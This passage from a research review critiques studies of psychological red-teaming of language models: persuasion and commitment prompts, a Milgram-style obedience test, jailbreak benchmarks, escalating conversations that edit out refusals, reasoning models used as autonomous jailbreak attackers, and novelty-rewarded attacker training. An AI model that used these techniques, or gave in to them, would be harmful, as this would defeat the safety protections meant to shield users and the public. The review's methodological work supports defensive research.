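Commitment accounts for about a third of the total lift across the seven principles, but it has the least closely matched control. In the test condition, the model answers an easier, related request before receiving the real one, while in the control it receives only the real one. The conditions therefore differ in the number of turns, the amount of related material, and whether the conversation contains an example of the model complying.

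In a harmless example from 2025, Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4o mini call the user a bozo before asking it for a stronger insult, and its compliance rose from 19% to 100%. The model may have been acting consistently with its earlier compliance, or it may simply have continued a text in which an insult follows a request for one.

In the 2026 experiment, related material in the conversation evidently wasn't enough to raise compliance, at least when the user supplied it. In the published example for reciprocity, the user gives the model written material on an easier, related request in both the control and the persuasive version. Compliance was 24% for the control and 31% for the persuasive version, well below the 47% for the direct request. This suggests that the model's own earlier answer matters, although the reciprocity prompts also differ from the earlier pair in other ways.

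Both remaining explanations, consistency and imitation, depend on that earlier answer. A better control would keep two turns but make the first an unrelated request that the model readily fulfils. An effect caused by imitating a specific pattern should then weaken, while one caused by commitment in the human sense might persist if any earlier cooperation is enough to produce it.

Reversing the order might also separate them. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request that they expect to be refused, then makes a smaller one. People become more likely to accept the smaller request, which psychologists usually explain as returning a concession. A model that continues the pattern of the conversation should instead become more likely to refuse the smaller request, because it has just refused the large one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language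 Models* (2026) examines this technique.

An 83% compliance rate is a serious failure for a developer, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters more for deciding whether psychology contributed anything. If imitation is responsible, any transcript of agreeable replies should work, and a tester could have found the weakness without knowing about the psychology of commitment.

### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results

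The earlier experiment on GPT-4o mini produced a much larger effect. Across 28,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues found that the model complied 33.3% of the time with control prompts and 72.0% of the time with persuasion prompts, an increase of almost 39 percentage points. Without commitment, the increase falls to 30 points, compared with 12 in 2026. This difference may not mean that models became less than half as persuadable in a year.

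Too much changed between the 2025 and 2026 experiments to compare their results directly. The 2025 experiment tested one small model that did not reason before answering, while the 2026 one used new prompts and tested three reasoning models from different companies. The judge gave only a yes or no in 2025, but in 2026 it could also record a partial answer, which counts towards the overall rate. Some hedged replies that the first judge would have marked as refusals may therefore count as compliance in 2026.

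The requests also differed, but the results don't strongly support Meincke and colleagues' suggestion that the 2025 lift was larger partly because an insult is an easier request. Half of the 2025 conversations asked about a regulated drug instead. The lift was 38 points for those conversations, almost the same as the 39 for the insult. GPT-4o mini also complied with the drug controls more often (38.5%) than with the insult controls (28.1%).

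In 2026 the researchers deliberately chose requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the similar control rates, 33% and 35%, also do not show that the two sets of models were equally willing to refuse. With stricter models, the researchers would have chosen milder requests, and the control rate might have been about the same.

The 2025 results also varied widely within the same model. When Meincke and colleagues tested three more insults and two more drugs in another 70,000 conversations, the lift fell to 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied by request.

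Their pilot on the larger GPT-4o used the same prompts, which allows a fairer comparison between models. Of the 49 combinations of request and principle, 12 had 100% compliance with the control prompts, and another 10 had zero compliance with the control prompts and no effect from persuasion. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. That somewhat overstates the effect, because the group of 10 was excluded partly for showing none. Across all 49, the average increase is at most six percentage points.

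To measure progress cleanly, researchers would have to run the old and new models on the same requests, with the same prompts and judge. They would also need several wordings of each principle, since newer models may have learned to recognise the old ones. No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment with its original prompts. The 2026 study is a partial replication by mostly the same team, and it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

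### Obedience to repeated orders

Persuasion in these experiments takes one or two turns, whereas Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s examined sustained pressure. An experimenter ordered each participant to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner played by an actor. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) recounts that 26 of the 40 participants in the first version continued to the end of the series.

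In 2026, researchers put 11 open-weight models in the position of Milgram's participants. Scripts played the experimenter and the learner. The model faced 12 shock buttons in turn, and each time had to state whether it pressed the button or refused, with a comment if it wished. When it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in the course of a trial. The researchers varied three things:

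- whether the model's comments stayed in the conversation or disappeared, leaving only its choices;
- whether the experimenter's last demand included a threat to shut the model down;
- whether the program filled in every second answer as a press, without asking the model.

This made eight conditions. With 30 trials per model in each, there were 2,640 trials.

The models reached the last button in 800 of them, or 30%. Three models, Gemma-3n, LFM2 and gpt-oss-20B, accounted for 615 of the 800. Kimi-K2.5 never reached the last button, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so once. The researchers concluded that most models reached or approached the final shock, and ten of the 11 did reach it at least once. But in the condition most like Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no answers filled in, the models reached the last button in 65 of 330 trials, or 20%, compared with 65% for Milgram's participants.

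Deleting the comments had the clearest effect. Models reached the last button in 36% of trials without their comments and 25% with them. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek-V3, which reached it in 66 of 120 trials without comments and 8 of 120 with them. The comments often contained doubts, and deleting them left the model with only a list of its own presses. This fits the idea that a model continues patterns it finds in the conversation. It also fits a version of the consistency explanation, since a record of doubts gives the model a reason to refuse as well as a pattern to follow.

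Filling in answers raised the rate from 26% to 35%, but the rise could easily come from having fewer chances to refuse, rather than from past compliance leading to more. A model whose every second answer is filled in has to agree only six times to reach the last button, instead of 12. If it had a 90% chance of agreeing each time, regardless of what came before, it would reach the end in 28% of ordinary trials and 53% of those with answers filled in.

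A more basic limitation is that all eight conditions included an experimenter who gave orders, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done without one. Some models might have pressed every button anyway because the task seemed to call for it. The threat of shutdown was the only change to the pressure itself, and it made almost no difference (31% with it and 30% without).

The software may also have caused some of the obedience. When a model gave an answer in the wrong format, the software discarded it and asked again. The two gpt-oss models gave about two to eight malformed answers for every valid refusal. The researchers suspect that many of these were refusals, in which case the software gave the models another chance to comply each time it discarded one. They did not check this, and they ran no tests of statistical significance.

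Models may also reproduce behaviour described in their training data when tested on such a famous experiment. The 2022 study that used language models to simulate human participants added an unfamiliar scenario to address this possibility.

Other researchers have since tried related designs. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about ten million clinical scenarios, each presented under either a neutral condition or one of six kinds of pressure inspired by Milgram. The neutral condition provides a baseline, which the shock experiment on 11 models lacks. Ziv Ben-Zion described another digital version of Milgram's study to Calcalist, with agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi. Neither study repeats the shock experiment, so its results rest on a single set of trials for now.

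### A defence that sometimes backfires

Matched prompts can test defences as well as attacks. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) describes seven weaknesses in language models that resemble human ones, grouped under the name CCS-7. They include inventing sources to seem knowledgeable, absorbing false claims from the conversation, and being swayed by emotional language. Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven models, using neutral prompts, prompts meant to trigger each weakness, and the same triggering prompts after an instruction to think first and verify.

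The instruction came from a lesson for people. In a randomised trial with 151 participants, those who took a three-minute version scored 65.3% on a set of security decisions, compared with 57.4% for the rest. Its effect on the models was much less even. Aydin measured it as

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\text{failure rate with the defence}}{\text{failure rate without it}},$$

so that 1 means the defence removed the failure and a negative number means it made things worse.

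A companion paper, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025), tested defences that used a different instruction for each weakness. In the full table, the results range from complete removal of one failure to a 271% increase in another. The paper's summary wrongly calls these "identical defenses" and gives a narrower range, from a 96% reduction in failures for emotional language in the model Kimi to a 135% increase for false claims in the model Mistral.

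It is fairer to compare the models on one weakness at a time. For emotional language, the defence reduced the problem by 96% in Kimi and increased it by 70% in Mistral. This supports Aydin's main conclusion, that developers should test a defence on each model before relying on it. But the study measured the change in how many emotional words each model used, which may have little to do with whether its advice was sound.

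The measure for false claims has a worse problem, because it counted how many of the planted claims appeared in the model's answer and so could score a correction as a failure. A model told to verify a claim is likely to mention it, if only to say that it is wrong. If those mentions were counted, some of the 135% increase would be the defence working as intended. The 135% figure corresponds to a rise from 30.3% to 71.2%, but elsewhere Aydin gives the same result as a rise from 40% to 88%, which would be a 120% increase.

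Rescoring greatly changed the results for invented sources. In the first paper, the defence reduced this failure by 58% in the median model. In the companion paper, which uses the same trials, Aydin counts only the answers that gave a source, and the median reduction is zero. The defence apparently made some models stop citing sources, which may be a worthwhile improvement, without making the other models' citations more accurate.

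The design also lacks a condition in which the defensive instruction precedes a neutral prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the instruction protects against the attack or changes how the model answers everything. An irrelevant instruction of the same length would also help, as Hu and Qu's neutral reminders suggest.

No independent replication seems to exist, and the companion paper is not a replication. The closest comparison is a test in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, in which people told models to cheat for them in a game of reporting die rolls. Without any defence, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers then gave all four models the same three warnings against dishonesty, either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. The warnings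 ranged from a general reminder about fairness to an outright ban on misreporting, and overall they reduced compliance. None of them required the model to verify anything it could not check.

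## Benchmark tests of persuasion, bias and gradual commitment

A matched experiment isolates one feature of a prompt, but a benchmark test measures how often a whole method succeeds. That success rate depends on the method's wording, the program that chooses the next attempt, the number of attempts and the judge. Because any of these can raise the score, a higher score is good evidence that a method works but doesn't reliably show why it works.

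Many benchmark tests also allow several attempts at each request, and count the request as a success for the tester if any attempt works. With $N$ requests and up to $k$ attempts at each, the attack success rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} J(R_{ij};P_i),$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0) on the response $R_{ij}$ to attempt $j$ at request $P_i$. One success in 400 attempts counts as much as 400 successes, so extra attempts can raise the rate but never lower it.

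### Forty persuasion techniques

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents an early benchmark of persuasion. It lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and groups them under 13 broader strategies, such as appeals to credibility, social norms, scarcity and emotion. It classes some of the techniques, such as threats and false promises, as unethical. Each technique has a definition and a harmless example of someone trying to persuade a smoker to quit.

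They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small set of examples) to rewrite a request using a named technique. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The first test used GPT-3.5 as the target too. It covered 14 areas of risk, with three requests in each, 40 techniques and 20 rewrites per technique:

$$14 \times 3 \times 40 \times 20 = 33{,}600 \text{ prompts}.$$

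GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but some persuasive rewrites succeeded in each of the 14 areas. For certain combinations of technique and area, more than 60% succeeded. No technique worked best in every area, and one that did well on unlicensed legal advice did much worse on political campaigning. Zeng and colleagues also checked the rewrites and found that 92.9% used the intended technique.

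The headline figure comes from a second test, with 50 requests and five models. A trial meant running through all 40 techniques and stopping at the first success. Zeng and colleagues allowed ten trials, or up to 400 prompts per request, and reached 92% on Llama-2 and GPT-4 and 94% on GPT-3.5. To see how much a budget of that size can do, suppose that every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

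$$1-(1-p)^{400},$$

which reaches 92% when $p$ is only about 0.6%. The real chances were uneven and sometimes far higher, as the first test showed. But the 92% alone can't distinguish a very persuasive method from a very persistent one.

A tighter comparison allowed three trials and gave a standard rewriting method a similar number of prompts. Persuasion still did better on the same three models, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain its success. But Zeng and colleagues had trained their rewriting model on 230 persuasive prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5, an advantage the standard method didn't have.

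They also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 gave in sooner than GPT-3.5. The evidence for this is thin. After three trials the rates were 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 had given in on one more request than GPT-4. Much like the parahuman argument, they propose that persuasion works because models learn from text full of it. They note that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in one large collection of web text, but this count shows only how often people write about persuasion, not how often it succeeds in what they write.

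All 40 techniques were written as single messages, including foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, which take two requests when used between people. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* points out that the one-message version of door-in-the-face contains no actual refusal. A poor score for that version is therefore little evidence about the technique psychologists studied.

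### A search through 154 biases

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, replaced persuasion techniques with cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound judgement. Their method, CognitiveAttack, trains a model to choose biases from a pool of 154 and rewrite a request to exploit them. The pool includes authority bias, anchoring (letting a first figure or impression pull later judgements towards it) and the gambler's fallacy (believing that good luck is due after a run of bad luck). Because the pool comes from a taxonomy that other researchers made for work on information visualisation, it also includes entries that seem hard to exploit in a request, such as childhood amnesia and the feeling that a word is on the tip of one's tongue.

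Training has three stages. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first rewrites harmful requests and names the biases it has used, producing about 7,000 examples with one bias and 5,000 with several. Yang and colleagues fine-tune a smaller model on these examples. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model rewrites a request, a target responds, and a judge's rating determines the reward:

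$$R = \alpha S + (1-\alpha) I, \qquad S = \frac{2(s-1)}{4} - 1.$$

Here $s$ is the judge's rating of the response, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the second formula converts it to a scale from −1 to 1. The intent score $I$, on the same scale, measures how well the rewritten request keeps the aim of the original. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A rating of 4 gives $S = 0.5$. With an intent score of 0.8 and equal weights, the reward is

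$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65.$$

Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.8, which lowers the reward in this example to 0.56. The intent judge scores each prompt as −1, 0 or 1, so a score of 0.8 could only be an average over several prompts.

With that weight, intent counts for fairly little. A rewrite on an unrelated subject that drew a response rated 5 would earn $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, the same as a faithful rewrite that drew a response rated 4 ($0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$). In practice the model seems to have rarely changed the subject, since Yang and colleagues report an average intent score of 98.2% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

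The reward also doesn't measure variety, so an attacker that applies one successful pattern to every request gets the same reward as one that finds a hundred. The training therefore doesn't reward the attacker for exploring most of the 154 biases, and a high success rate doesn't show that it did. Successful prompts most often combined two to five biases, and a few biases, such as authority bias and optimism bias, recurred often.

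Yang and colleagues tested the method on 30 models using HarmBench, with up to three attempts per request. It succeeded 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.6% for the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues and 7.7% for direct requests. Excluding the four models that were also targets during training barely changes the averages for the two methods, which become 58.5% and 29.5%. The rates are less exact than their one decimal place suggests, since Yang and colleagues report 71.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in one table and 64.1% in another.

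It is harder to say how much of the 60.1% is due to the biases. In a smaller test on four models, a version that relied on prompting alone succeeded 24% of the time on average. Fine-tuning raised that to 39%, and most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the judge's ratings, which raised it to 86%. The comparison doesn't include a rewriting model trained with the same reward but no list of biases. If such a model did just as well, the biases would be little more than a description of what the attacker had learned to write.

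Yang and colleagues used a model to label the biases in other people's jailbreaks. The model identified the illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over events than one does, in 71% of 114 prompts written by hand and 45% of 64 prompts from a standard automatic method. Probably nobody designed these prompts with that bias in mind. A label that fits so many unrelated prompts doesn't help predict which will work.

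Yang and colleagues also tested biases in pairs. Some pairs did better than the same biases used separately. Others did worse, which the researchers attribute to "cognitive conflict" within the target, but a prompt that makes two unrelated appeals may just be muddled. The test used 50 requests, so one extra success moves a rate by two percentage points, and among so many pairs some would look helpful or harmful by luck. It is plausible that combined biases can interfere with each other, but I would not trust the ranking of particular pairs unless the test were repeated on new requests.

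In their main results table, CA is CognitiveAttack and CO is Cognitive Overload, an older method meant to strain a model's capacity with confusing or convoluted requests. Cognitive Overload averaged 6.3%, slightly below the 7.7% for direct requests, so borrowing an idea from cognitive science evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement on simply asking. Two Mistral models caused this result because they answered nearly half of the direct requests but few of the convoluted ones. On the other 28 models, Cognitive Overload averaged 6.3% and direct requests 4.9%.

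### Conversations that escalate

The foot-in-the-door technique suits a conversation better than a single message. Wang and colleagues tested a method that escalates from innocuous requests to harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives the method's average success rate as about 84%.

In another paper called *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) report an average attack success rate of 94% across seven models. An assistant model writes a series of 12 requests that lead from a harmless question to the request being tested. When the target refuses, the program either adds an intermediate step or asks the target to revise its previous answer. The researchers allowed three attempts per request and used about 16 queries on average. GPT-4o judged whether each response was harmful and whether it answered the original request.

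The 94% average is for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests. The average on 80 requests from HarmBench was 91%. The best competing conversational method reached 59% on JailbreakBench and 55% on HarmBench, and the best single-message method reached 75% and 61%. GPT-4o, the most resistant of the seven models, failed on 88% of the JailbreakBench requests and 84% of the HarmBench requests.

Gradual commitment may not account for all of these large differences. When the target refuses a step, the program removes that request from the conversation before continuing, so the target sees a record in which it has only ever agreed, which would be impossible with a human subject. In the shock experiment, removing the models' own comments, which often contained doubts, made them more obedient. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* also cites a multilingual red-teaming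 study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the requests that met an immediate refusal were probably harder to begin with. Still, editing out refusals could account for a good part of the 94%.

A tester could find out by changing one part of the method at a time. *MT-JailBench* (2026) would allow this because it separates the overall strategy of a conversational attack from the way a program generates prompts, refines them, evaluates responses and decides what to do after a refusal. Running the same escalating requests with refusals left in the conversation would be especially informative.

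Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, used a simpler comparison to isolate the effect of the earlier messages in a conversation. They had GPT-5 generate 1,500 five-message scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They sent each target model the whole conversation, then sent the last message alone in a new conversation. The table gives the attack success rates.

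| Target | Illegal activities: last message alone | Illegal activities: whole conversation | Offensive content: last message alone | Offensive content: whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
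| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the earlier messages in the conversation considerably raised the last message's success rate on most of the OpenAI models. For offensive content, the last message usually worked by itself, and the earlier messages sometimes lowered its success rate. Whole conversations succeeded most often on offensive content, but most of those successes did not need gradual commitment.

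The comparison shows that earlier messages matter, but not which aspect of them does. They add related discussion and several cooperative answers from the target, and they make the conversation longer. Five messages that began on an unrelated subject would have been a useful further control. Based on their design, Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence where a safety system checks the latest request separately from the conversation around it. This should help when a request succeeds because of the conversation, but it would do little about the offensive requests that succeeded alone.

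### Reasoning models as persuaders

The attackers in these tests follow a script or a trained pattern. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*, let the attacker plan the conversation itself. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text that the target can't see before they write each message: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received a harmful objective and general instructions, then conversed with a target for ten turns. With 70 objectives and nine targets, this made

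$$4 \times 9 \times 70 \times 10 = 25{,}200 \text{ messages to targets}.$$

Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 5, and the researchers reserved 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. An objective counted as a success if any response in its 36 conversations, across all attackers and targets, scored 5. The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 objectives. The share of individual responses that scored 5 ranged from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

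Both measures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 97.14% figure means that, for almost every objective, at least one combination of attacker and target produced a success. It doesn't mean that a given attacker will usually defeat a given target, and results varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 achieved the maximum score on 90% of the objectives across the nine targets, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%, partly because it kept explaining its strategy to the target.

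Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they sent the objectives directly to the targets. Even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave top-scoring responses to only about 4% of them, so the conversation clearly contributed to the attacks' success. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before responding, as the attacker on a subset of the objectives. Only four of 900 responses reached the top score, which led them to conclude that reasoning is essential. The result supports this conclusion, but it comes from one non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 235B's results show that reasoning alone isn't enough.

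Calling the attackers "autonomous" also needs some qualification, because their instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear to work. The attackers mostly used the suggested strategies. They flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%. These figures don't show which strategies worked, and in the matched experiment by Meincke and colleagues, flattery did worse than a direct request.

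The researchers also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining the safety training of other models. Testing four attackers from different companies can't establish this trend. That would require testing a series of models from one developer as attackers against the same targets.

In a small test of one defence, the researchers added a fixed reminder to every message that the target should refuse if any earlier message had contained a harmful request. DeepSeek-R1 then obtained only five top-scoring responses from 900 messages. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse in harmless conversations.

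### Asking for less after a refusal

The models tested in these benchmarks all date from 2025 or earlier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* covers several released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its main test uses much milder requests. The author, Til Jordan, prepared 60 pairs of requests. The smaller request in each pair asks for one critical opinion about a type of institution, while the larger one demands a ranking of every such institution and insists that the ranking is objectively correct.

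Nine models received the smaller request in four situations: alone, after refusing the larger request, after answering a harmless factual question on the subject, and after refusing a large request about something else. Jordan ran each combination ten times and counted a response as compliant only if judges from two other companies agreed.

The door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on different models. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after first refusing a larger request. Three other Claude models also became more compliant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and compliance by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by about 16 percentage points each. Two smaller models showed no clear change.

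This is hard to account for with any single explanation, because imitation should have made every model refuse more often, while returning a concession should have made every model comply more often. However, all nine models complied less after refusing an unrelated request than after refusing the related one.

The harmless question also bears on foot-in-the-door. Answering it first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. GPT-5 mini, which Meincke and colleagues had also tested, went from 46.0% to 11.5%. In their experiment an earlier agreement raised compliance, so cooperation alone evidently isn't enough to raise it. Perhaps the first request has to resemble the second, which would be the case if the model were imitating its previous answer. The harmless question, being factual, may also have led the models to treat the conversation as one about facts, making them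 less willing to offer an opinion.

Jordan's results come from questions of one narrow type, each chosen because Opus 5 had refused it at least once. The results did not hold for requests from public benchmarks. In a test of six models, each on requests it had sometimes refused, none became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

Changing what a request asked for reduced refusals much more than any technique did. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models no longer refused 263 of them. A judge comparing these answers with the original requests should not call them jailbreaks, because the models never supplied the usable material.

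### Image generators

Tests of image generators can draw on how people perceive pictures instead of looking for a human weakness in the model. *CogMorph* (Jing, Ying and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people judge an object by its surroundings, so a gun in a museum display is less disturbing than one in a violent scene. The program keeps the main subject of a prompt and makes its context more disturbing. The researchers tested it with 1,176 prompts in ten categories of harm and measured how often the new image scored as more toxic than the original. This happened 66.13% of the time on the open model SDXL, compared with 35% to 51% for three other methods, and 56.56% of the time on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Random variation alone would raise the score in up to half the cases, so these rates are less dramatic than they look. A stricter measure, which required the prompt to get past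 a safety filter and produce an image with some toxicity, gave 13.54% for SDXL and 12.17% for DALL·E 3. Jing and colleagues also built the automatic scorer, and their method adds the sort of visual detail that such a scorer detects. The test shows that harmful context can get past a filter, but it provides little evidence about whether image models think like people.

### Where models failed and which ones resisted

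Failure rates varied by subject. Zeng and colleagues had most success with fraud and illegal activity, and less with hate, harassment and violence. In tests that included newer models, Yang and colleagues also found high rates for fraud, as well as for personal financial advice and political campaigning, and the lowest rates for hate, harassment and violence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that hateful content is easier to train against because developers can define it more clearly. A request for financial advice, by contrast, may be harmful or ordinary depending on details that the model can't check.

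The OpenAI models often answered Kumarappan and Mujoo's offensive requests, which seems to contradict this. But those requests were for an account of an offensive view from the perspective of someone who holds it, which a model could treat as an exercise in explanation. Whether answering them should count as a failure depends on the developer's policy.

The practical harm these failures would cause is also unclear. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of the material their target models produced, but could not confirm that all of it was accurate. A top score therefore shows that a model stopped refusing and gave detailed guidance, which may not have been correct.

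Anthropic's Claude models resisted most consistently. The persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues never succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three trials. CognitiveAttack succeeded on Claude 3 Haiku 13.8% of the time, and the reasoning attackers obtained a top-scoring response from Claude 4 Sonnet on two of 70 objectives. CognitiveAttack also had fairly low success rates on some of OpenAI's reasoning models, with 12.8% on o4-mini and 18.0% on o1-mini.

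This resistance doesn't seem specific to psychological attacks. The standard attacks that Zeng and colleagues ran on the two early Claude models succeeded at most 4% of the time, so those models may have refused suspicious requests of every kind. These success rates don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and Wei and colleagues had found an early Claude model refusing harmless role-play. But door-in-the-face worked best on Claude models, though with far less serious requests.

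Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that one test is not enough to call a model resistant. Kumarappan and Mujoo described it as nearly immune, with an average attack success rate of 0.1%, but Hagendorff and colleagues obtained a top-scoring response from it on 71.43% of their objectives. The two tests used different requests and judges. They also differed in that Kumarappan and Mujoo sent a fixed series of five messages, while each of Hagendorff's four attackers had ten turns and could change its approach whenever the model refused.

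## Automated testers modelled on curiosity, memory and self-monitoring

A tester that changes its approach in response to results, as Hagendorff's attackers did, is carrying out a search. To compare searches, it helps to know what the tester varies, what feedback it receives, what it remembers and when it stops.

A tester can vary a few words, the whole prompt, the plan of a conversation, or the program that writes the prompts. Its feedback may be a simple success or failure, a grade, or written criticism from another model. Some testers start afresh with each prompt, while others keep a record of everything they have tried. Most stop at the first success or when they run out of queries. Those that stop at the first success don't look for other ways to cause the same failure.

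The simplest search is blind sampling, which draws each prompt independently of earlier results. Hill-climbing alters the best prompt so far and keeps the alteration if the score improves. It usually succeeds more often per attempt than blind sampling, but it needs scores that vary. If the target refuses everything, every prompt scores zero and the search has no basis for choosing between them. A novelty search also rewards prompts for differing from earlier ones, so it tends to try other methods even after finding one that works.

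### What a reward for novelty changes

Suppose a tester wants a model to insult the user, and role-play works 50% of the time, flattery 40% and translation 30%. Blind sampling that uses each method equally often gets about 40 successes in 100 attempts, including some from each method.

If success is the only reward, the best policy is to use role-play every time, which gives 50 successes of the same kind. Flattery and translation also expose weaknesses, but each attempt that uses them lowers the expected reward.

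Now subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to half the share of earlier attempts that were of the same kind. The more the tester uses role-play, the less role-play pays, so it starts to switch. It settles where all three kinds pay equally. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the shares of role-play, flattery and translation, that means

$$0.5 - 0.5a = 0.4 - 0.5b = 0.3 - 0.5c, \qquad a+b+c=1,$$

which gives shares of about 53%, 33% and 13%. The tester now gets 44 successes in 100 attempts, giving up six in exchange for two more kinds of failure.

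The result depends on the weight of the penalty. If the weight is 0.1 or less, instead of 0.5, the tester still uses only role-play. If the weight is 5 and there is a fourth kind of prompt that never works, the tester spends 19% of its attempts on that kind because it is comparatively new.

The example is also easier than the real problem because its prompts are already labelled by kind. A real program has to decide from the text alone whether two prompts are of the same kind, which causes most of the difficulties with novelty rewards.

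### How trained attackers narrow

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured what a success-only reward does in practice. An attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a target model answered them, and a judge gave each attack a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training program then compared each reward with the average $\bar r$ for the same request, scaled by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

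$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the attacker more likely to write that attack again. If only one of the 16 attacks succeeds, its $A_i$ is just under 4, while each failure gets about −0.25, so the success affects the attacker much more than any single failure does. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the attacker learns nothing from them.

Tava measured variety with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent a text's meaning. In three runs of 24 attacker updates, the average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%, while the success rate of the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

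The attacks also grew longer, which can affect embedding distances. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so a short test could have missed the later decline.

This attacker had no list of strategies to follow, so its choices are interesting for psychological red-teaming. Claims of authority never accounted for more than 2.8% of successes in any update. This doesn't show that such claims fail, because the program gave each attack only one label and the attacker may never have explored them properly. But searching only for success evidently doesn't necessarily lead to the persuasion principles that psychologists would try.

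Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that a learning target delayed the narrowing but did not cause it. Tava kept the target fixed in one run to test whether the narrowing occurred because the target learned to refuse most attacks, leaving the attacker with few that worked. After 12 updates, the attacker with the fixed target retained 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for an attacker whose target kept learning. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%.

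New attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the others. A reward based only on success therefore pushes the attacker closer to its own past successes with each update. According to Tava, this reward probably caused the narrowing. But the experiment had only one run per condition and never varied the reward, so it could not establish the cause.

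### Curiosity

In machine learning, "curiosity" usually means a reward for reaching something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied it to an attacker that had earned reward only for toxic replies. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, their training maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{wording}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x).$$

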